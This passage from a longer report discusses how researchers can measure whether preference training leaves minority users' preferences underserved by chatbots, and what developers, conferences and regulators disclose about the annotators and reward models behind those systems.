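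The survey's 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

That gives about 8 points for the minority's 80% and 3 points for the larger group's 70%. The gap between the groups is 50 points, with a margin of about 8, so chance can't explain it. The conclusion is less secure if the groups differ less or the sample is smaller:

| Minority members who prefer B | Respondents (minority members) | Gap between the groups | Margin of error |
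|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 (100) | 50 points | 8 points |
| 55% | 1,000 (100) | 25 points | 10 points |
| 40% | 1,000 (100) | 10 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 200 (20) | 50 points | 19 points |
| 40% | 200 (20) | 10 points | 22 points |

If 55% of minority respondents want B, the chatbot clearly serves the minority worse, but the researcher can't conclude that most of the minority wants B, because the true share could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. If 40% want B, most people in both groups want A and get it, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. With only 200 respondents, the researcher could still detect the 50-point gap but would be very unlikely to detect a 10-point gap.

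Recruiting 500 people from each group would cut the margin of error on the 10-point gap from 10 points to about 6 without increasing the total number of respondents. The researcher must then weight each group by its real share of the population before fitting the reward model. Without this weighting, A would seem to have only 45% support in the original case, and the trained chatbot would give B 88% of the time.

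She should also choose the prompts in advance. If she tested 50 prompts on which the groups didn't differ, two or three would probably show a statistically significant gap by chance. Asking each person about more prompts doesn't make up for a small group, because the sample is still 20 people even if each of them answers 50 questions.

### Separating the reward model from pretraining

The finished chatbot gives 20% of the minority their preferred answer, but this figure alone doesn't show that the reward model is responsible. The researcher also needs to ask the starting model the same questions. If the starting model already gave A 90% of the time, only 26% of the minority would have received their preferred answer before training, so training would have lowered that share by 6 percentage points rather than 30.

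The right starting model for comparison is the one just before preference training, after any fine-tuning on example answers. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout training and asked each copy 550 questions adapted from PRISM. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on recorded chats, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change happened in the first tenth of the fine-tuning. A researcher who used the raw pretrained model for comparison would wrongly attribute this shift to the reward model.

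Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually changed the models' positions much less, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. However, training against a reward model raised support on questions about climate change by 20 points, enough to matter in a study of social effects. DPO on the same data raised support by 1 point and opposition by 10. Researchers who compare reward models should therefore use the same training algorithm for each.

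The most direct control is to train one starting model against two reward models that differ in a single respect, such as whether they include the minority's votes. In the worked case, leaving those votes out would make almost no difference. Support for A would be 70%, and the trained chatbot would give A 99.98% of the time instead of 99.8%. About 20% of the minority would get the answer they want either way. Recruiting a more representative sample would not fix this, because the problem comes from the single score and the small β.

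A researcher can measure what the reward model inherited from pretraining by repeating the Llama and Gemma experiment by Christian and colleagues, with several runs of each version to see how much the results vary by chance. Small models need less compute but may understate the problem. Christian and colleagues found that the difference in how the Llama and Gemma language models themselves favoured "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size.

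The rewards implied by changes in probability, which the sixth section used for dialects, offer another check. For answers A and B, the implied difference in reward is

$$\hat r(A)-\hat r(B) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{after}}(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(B)}\right]$$

(Christian and colleagues use the inverse of β.) In the worked case this gives 0.1 × ln(490), or 0.62, the same as the gap in the reward model. Such a value can be calculated for any change in a model, whatever the cause, so it doesn't by itself prove that the reward model caused the change. But if it differs greatly from the reward model's actual gap, either something else changed the chatbot or training stopped well short of the ideal policy.

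Each source of candidate answers should write answers on both sides of the question being studied. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, even after accounting for their training data. If a Llama model wrote all the answers that stress duty and a Qwen model wrote all those that stress careers, a Llama-based reward model could score the duty answers higher just because a Llama model wrote them, and researchers could mistake this for a preference for duty.

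A researcher who lacks the resources to train a policy can have the starting model write several answers and use each reward model to select one. Any difference between the selected answers then comes from the reward models. But this method can't produce an answer that the starting model never writes, and it may not predict how full training would change the chatbot.

### Testing the policy with people

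The final test randomly assigns people to chatbots that differ only in their reward model. Participants should bring their own questions where possible, and the researcher should measure the outcome she named at the start, such as whether participants found the advice useful a month later. Giving people a chatbot she expects to harm them would be wrong, so one group could use the developer's current chatbot and the other an attempted improvement.

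People can also push back in a conversation. Wu and Bodhwani point out that comparing fixed responses can't establish whether users can find other views, steer the system or correct its mistaken assumptions about them. In the worked case, suppose half the minority members who want B but get A ask for another perspective and then receive B. The share who eventually get the answer they want rises from 20% to 60%. For those who asked, the harm is the extra effort, which is much smaller than the harm of missing the advice altogether.

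A user test needs about 400 minority members for each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in a yes-or-no outcome. Comparing two chatbots therefore takes 800, and recruiting them from the general public without targeting the group would mean enrolling about 8,000 people. Showing that the change affects the minority more than everyone else requires an even larger sample.

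Even a large trial of this kind can miss effects on society. If a chatbot narrows public debate, people assigned to the other chatbot still read the same news and talk to the same neighbours, so both groups may change together. Randomly assigning whole schools or towns, and following them for months, would be a better test. It would also be expensive, because precision depends mainly on the number of towns, not residents.

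### What conferences require

Most researchers describe the social effects of their work in the papers they submit to conferences. The rules differ at three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and at ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing:

| Conference or system | Statement on social impact | What authors should report about the people behind the data |
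|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required, separate section optional | How well datasets represent the intended population |
| ICML 2026 | Required, but a stock sentence is enough in many cases | Nothing specific in the call for papers |
| ICLR 2027 | Recommended where a paper raises ethical questions | Nothing specific, though fairness and research with people are suggested topics |
| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist and a discussion of risks required | Annotators' recruitment, pay, demographics and location |

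In the NeurIPS checklist, which *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reproduces, authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts, and should explain why if they answer "no" or "not applicable". ICML's stock sentence is that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML exempts position papers because the paper itself should explain the impact.

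ACL Rolling Review's checklist is the most useful of these for work on reward models. It also includes a question about whether the research might benefit some people while harming others. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, but those who systematically skip relevant questions risk rejection without review. Readers can also check the answers, because ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the conferences would publish them with accepted papers.

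### Whether impact statements are informative

NeurIPS required every paper to include an impact statement in 2020, then replaced the rule with a checklist a year later. Ashurst and colleagues found that the statements averaged 169 words and that about 10% of papers effectively opted out. On average, statements contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Word counts can't show whether authors identified the right harms, and some did examine them thoroughly. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the organisers told authors that a statement alone couldn't lead to rejection, but also that papers might be rejected on ethical grounds.

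Requiring a section gets nearly everyone to write one, but doesn't guarantee that it has substance. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examined 16,067 language-processing papers from two conferences that require a limitations section, and found that only 95 lacked one. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that authors often wrote ethics statements without engaging with the ethics of their work. It recommends publishing good examples and asking for the statement a week before the paper is due.

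Ethics reviews also seem to change how papers are written more than how the research is done. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged and that were later resubmitted or published elsewhere. Of these, 217 showed no visible change related to the concern, 153 mainly changed the wording, and only 76 (17%) changed the methods or procedures in question. The study had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of those 76 might have changed anyway. It also couldn't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and some of the concerns may have been mistaken.

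Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, while researchers can still change their plans. This would help particularly with preference data, because a reviewer who sees only the finished paper can ask the researchers to admit that they left a group out, but by then it is usually too late to recruit that group.

### Writing up the result

Padmakumar and colleagues include a fairly candid social impacts statement in *Beyond the Binary*. In about 250 words, they warn that votes from a language model may introduce hidden biases and misrepresent groups of users. They say their work doesn't resolve how to represent minority viewpoints "without succumbing to the tyranny of the majority". They also question whether developers should combine preferences at all, and suggest that personalisation or adapting models to communities may be more promising.

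Padmakumar and colleagues don't support any of these warnings with measurements. They don't name a group that might lose out or a reference population. Their test data are guesses about votes, so the data can't show whether the method made predictions better or worse for any minority. They also didn't train a chatbot with the new reward model or test one with users. These omissions are reasonable for a short paper about a training method, but they leave readers without an estimate of how likely the social harms are.

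A study designed to measure those effects should report more. Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard: the form of pluralism that the study tests, the reference population and how the researchers sampled it, how they collected the judgements and candidate answers, how they obtained the model's responses, and which measure tests the claim. For the worked case, the main result could read:

> The trained chatbot gave 20% of the 100 minority respondents the answer they preferred (margin of error 8 points), compared with 70% of the 900 other respondents (margin of error 3 points). Before preference training, both figures were 50%. The study did not test whether users noticed the difference or acted on the advice.

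The write-up should also separate the finding from the judgement about what a chatbot ought to do. Someone who thinks it should follow the majority could accept that result and see no fault in the policy, while someone who puts the worst-served group first would want to change the policy.

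## What model developers report about social impact

Outside researchers can test a finished chatbot, but only its developer knows who chose between the answers used to train it. Developers publish some of this information in three kinds of documents.

A datasheet describes a dataset. For preference data, it could explain how the developer recruited annotators, what instructions they followed, how many judged each pair of answers, and which records the developer removed. A model card describes one model, including its intended uses, test results and known limits. A reward model can have its own card, which could name the reference population and show how well the model's scores predict each group's choices. A system card covers a model, its safeguards and the tests its developer ran before release. It could list every reward model, rubric and AI judge that shaped the chatbot, and compare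 the chatbot's answers before and after preference training.

Developers report little about social impact. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, counted 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face and found that 15.9% had documented evaluations and 2.2% had documented risks. Many are amateur projects, so these figures are weak evidence about large companies. But skill alone doesn't seem to lead developers to document risks. Among 789 open-source models on a competitive leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks and limitations.

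### What 186 release reports cover

The broadest evidence on larger developers comes from Reuel and colleagues, who collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them written entirely by outsiders. They scored each report and source from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven dimensions of social impact. A 0 means no evaluation, a 1 means a vague mention such as "We check for X", a 2 means a concrete result without much explanation, and a 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context.

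Evaluations by a model's own developer (first-party) averaged 0.77, while those by outsiders (third-party) averaged 2.64. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because a release report scored 0 on every dimension it left out, whereas an outside study of bias counted only towards bias. It is fairer to count only the release reports that cover a given dimension. In the published data, all 186 release reports averaged 0.70 on bias, but the 61 that covered it averaged about 2.1. Developers who report on bias do so in moderate detail, and the larger problem is that two-thirds of the reports don't mention it.

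The table shows how many release reports covered each dimension, and what a full account could reveal about representation:

| Dimension | Release reports covering it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 33% | Whether the model favours stereotypes |
| Sensitive content | 50% | Whether answers offend people in some cultures |
| Unequal performance | 35% | Which groups or languages get worse answers |
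| Environmental costs | 41% | Nothing |
| Privacy | 17% | Nothing about whose preferences count |
| Financial costs | 46% | At most, what the developer spent on annotation |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | Who did the work, and in what conditions |

The labour dimension comes closest to showing whose preferences trained a reward model. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluations of it should consider annotators' demographics, because moderation decisions affect which cultural perspectives remain in the training data. But a developer could score 3 by describing wages, working hours and psychological support in detail, without reporting what the workers preferred. The dimension also covers people who filter harmful text and don't compare answers at all.

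Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned labour. Reports from Anthropic and Meta averaged 0 on it, those from OpenAI 0.24 and those from Google 0.67. None of the outside sources covered it, because outsiders can't find out how many annotators a company hired, or where, unless the company tells them.

Tests for unequal performance can miss minority preferences. Researchers commonly apply the criteria they use for the best-served language or accent to all the others. This works for arithmetic, where everyone wants the same answer, but on a subjective prompt the shared criteria may reflect the majority's taste. If a grader rewards advice that protects a daughter's career, for example, a chatbot that gives such advice in every language will seem to treat everyone equally, even if speakers of some languages would prefer different advice.

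A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven dimensions without revealing whose preferences trained the reward model. Reuel and colleagues didn't design the scores to show this. They also scored how much developers reported, not whether the evaluations were sound.

### Why developers reported less about bias

Combining the quarterly figures shows how the average score for bias changed:

| Release date | Models | Average score for bias |
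|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 |
| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 |

Part of the fall in reporting could come from new developers who never reported much, but reporting also declined within companies. Meta described its bias evaluations well for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the data. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

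The rise in the third quarter of 2025 is encouraging but is based on only 11 models. Four reports with the top score and seven with no mention of bias would produce the same average, so the rise may only reflect which companies released models that summer.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, it was "something we downplay". Another said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations exist for it. Better evaluations would help a developer who doesn't know how to measure bias, but not one who would rather not publish the result.

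Interviewees gave a third reason, which applies to social impact in general. One said companies run these evaluations if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That would explain why developers report most often on sensitive content, since a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the company at once, while unwanted advice causes no scandal. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, and few participants came from outside Europe and North America.

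### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products, on how much they disclose about the whole process of building and selling a model. Each company gets one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. This third edition, from December 2025, is the latest.

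The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness. The team added 55 items, changed 36 and kept only nine unchanged, and the requirements often became stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been 49.

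Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic was among those that didn't agree, so the researchers compiled its report from public material. Lower participation affects the scores because companies that prepare their own reports tend to do better.

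Three of the 100 items concern the people who write or label training data. They cover the five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions those people received, and their pay, location and legal protections. Another item covers the learning objective of each training stage, which could reveal that the developer used a reward model. No item covers annotators' backgrounds or opinions, how many annotators judged each answer, or what the developer did when they disagreed.

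Even so, the Index shows a useful contrast. Developers disclose much more about how they want a model to behave than about the data they used to build it:

| Developer (model) | Items disclosed on acquiring data | Items disclosed on intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 100% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 33% | 75% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 8% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 67% |

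These models are now old, and the second column also covers web crawling, licensed text and synthetic data. But the pattern matches the findings in earlier sections. A reader can learn what each company intends from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, but not whose taste determines the choice between two answers that the document allows.

For several items in the Index, a company can also earn the point without disclosing the information, by explaining that a supplier holds it and naming the supplier. If the researchers accepted this for annotation, a company that hired its annotators through a contractor could earn the point without describing them.

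### Reporting after release

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what companies publish once people are using their models. The non-profit reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). It found that the leading developers had made significant progress in sharing information about usage, and moderate progress in sharing user feedback, reporting incidents and supporting research on societal impact. Other developers often lagged behind.

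Usage information helps define the reference population for assessing representation. Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's users live in India but only 5% of its preference judgements come from there. A researcher would need both figures to know where to look for a problem. Partnership on AI concludes that companies that host their own services can track how and why people use a model without compromising privacy. Companies could therefore publish the share of users in India fairly safely. Publishing the share of judgements requires disclosure about annotation, where developers have a poor record. The developers had published research on the risks AI poses to entry-level workers, but none on worker abuse or how companies source labour.

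Partnership on AI also found that the public still doesn't know how common harms are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that frontier models, the most capable ones, rarely come with results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time.

### System cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that developers had carried out 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different companies' cards, and in some cases a developer helped fund the organisation that evaluated its model. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because these focused on subjects other than social impact, such as biosecurity. An outside evaluator's name in a system card therefore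 does not show that anyone independent checked whose preferences the model reflects.

The cards and related documents describe annotators' jobs but give little other information about them. Readers can't tell from the descriptions of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 mentioned in the first section which countries or viewpoints the judgements came from.

A system card could also include a test of political even-handedness. A typical test sends the model matching requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending a tax cut and one for an essay attacking it, and compares the quality of the replies. This can detect a partisan slant but not a preference that doesn't follow party lines, and many minority preferences don't. For example, a chatbot could treat left and right identically and still tell supporters of both to put their careers before their parents.

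### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. It must cover where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and, where applicable, how the developer looked for identifiable biases. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for this documentation that also covers the methods and resources used for annotation. The answers could include some information about preference data, but regulators see them only on request, and developers don't have to publish them.

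Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The official template organises this summary by type of source, such as public datasets, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. A developer could fill it in correctly without describing its annotators. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the Index than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about areas such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, open-source developers remain largely exempt from strict reporting standards.

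A US executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It directed officials to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A vendor could supply all of these without describing its preference data. The order covers federal purchases and places no general duty on companies that sell chatbots to the public.

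### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that only developers have the information and many have little reason to share it. Outsiders can measure stereotypes in a chatbot's answers or compare the answers with an opinion survey, but they can't tell from them who the annotators were. Reuel and colleagues therefore call for policies that require more transparency from developers. Partnership on AI's earlier report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, is more cautious and recommends that policymakers explore where guidance and rules are needed.

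Voluntary pressure has led companies to disclose more, but a system that depends on goodwill gives outsiders the least information about the companies with the most to hide. In the 2024 edition of the Index, companies published new information on an average of about 17 items each. Some of that progress came from companies clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data, and participation collapsed the following year.

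The usual objection to disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. Detailed annotator instructions, rubric weights and the reward model itself could help a rival copy a product, but a summary of who the annotators were would help much less. Anthropic and OpenAI have already described their annotators for HH-RLHF and InstructGPT, but those were early research models, and a company may now see its network of expert annotators as a commercial advantage.

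IBM received full marks in 2025 for disclosing the resources used to build its model, so full disclosure is at least possible. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand this information before they buy. Developers of popular chatbots face different pressures, including copyright lawsuits that discourage them from describing any training data. A law could require developers to disclose information about annotators without making them list every training text.

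Annotators' privacy deserves more weight than it usually gets. If a company employs 40 annotators and publishes their ages, religions and home countries together, colleagues could identify some of them. It can reduce this risk by making the questions optional, publishing each trait separately and merging small groups. But merging hides whether a small group is represented at all. In a random panel of 40, a community that makes up 5% of the population would have two members on average, and about 13% of such panels would have none. One compromise is to publish broad categories and let an independent auditor see the full records under a duty of confidentiality.

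*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), similarly recommends documenting methods, datasets and uncertainty while withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the evaluation. Publishing every prompt in a test of representation could undermine it, because a developer could train the chatbot to do well on those prompts alone. An auditor should therefore keep some of them secret.

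Superficial compliance is harder to prevent. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps could encourage it, as compulsory impact statements did at conferences. A company could truthfully write that its annotators came from 30 countries even if one country supplied nearly all the judgements. A few prolific workers produced most of the HH-RLHF data, so a count of annotators would have been misleading. Rules that require companies to report shares of judgements, broken down in a standard way, make this harder to do than rules that require a statement on diversity.

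Compulsory reporting could also burden small developers. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that thorough evaluation takes expertise and money that volunteer projects may lack, and cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people found the risk section of a model card hardest to complete. The duty could instead fall on whoever collected the preferences or trained the reward model. A volunteer who uses a ready-made reward model would then only have to name it and link to its card. If the card has gaps, everyone who builds on that reward model will at least know about them.

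### What a developer would need to disclose

In the previous section's worked case, the reward model predicted the split correctly, but the trained chatbot almost always gave the majority's answer. A description of the annotators would not have exposed this, and neither would the reward model's accuracy. To check representation, an outsider needs information about each stage:

- The reference population, and how it compares with the people who use the chatbot.
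- The sources of the reward on subjective prompts, with the share that comes from paid annotators, users, AI judges, written rubrics and ready-made reward models.
- The number of annotators and the share of judgements from each country, language and broad demographic group, with small groups merged.
- The instructions annotators received, the number who judged each item, and the rules for combining votes and discarding records.
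- The reward model's predicted shares on a set of subjective prompts, next to the choices of people in each group, with sample sizes and margins of error.
- The chatbot's answers to the same prompts before and after preference training.
- The name of anyone outside the company who checked these figures, who paid them, and which records they saw.
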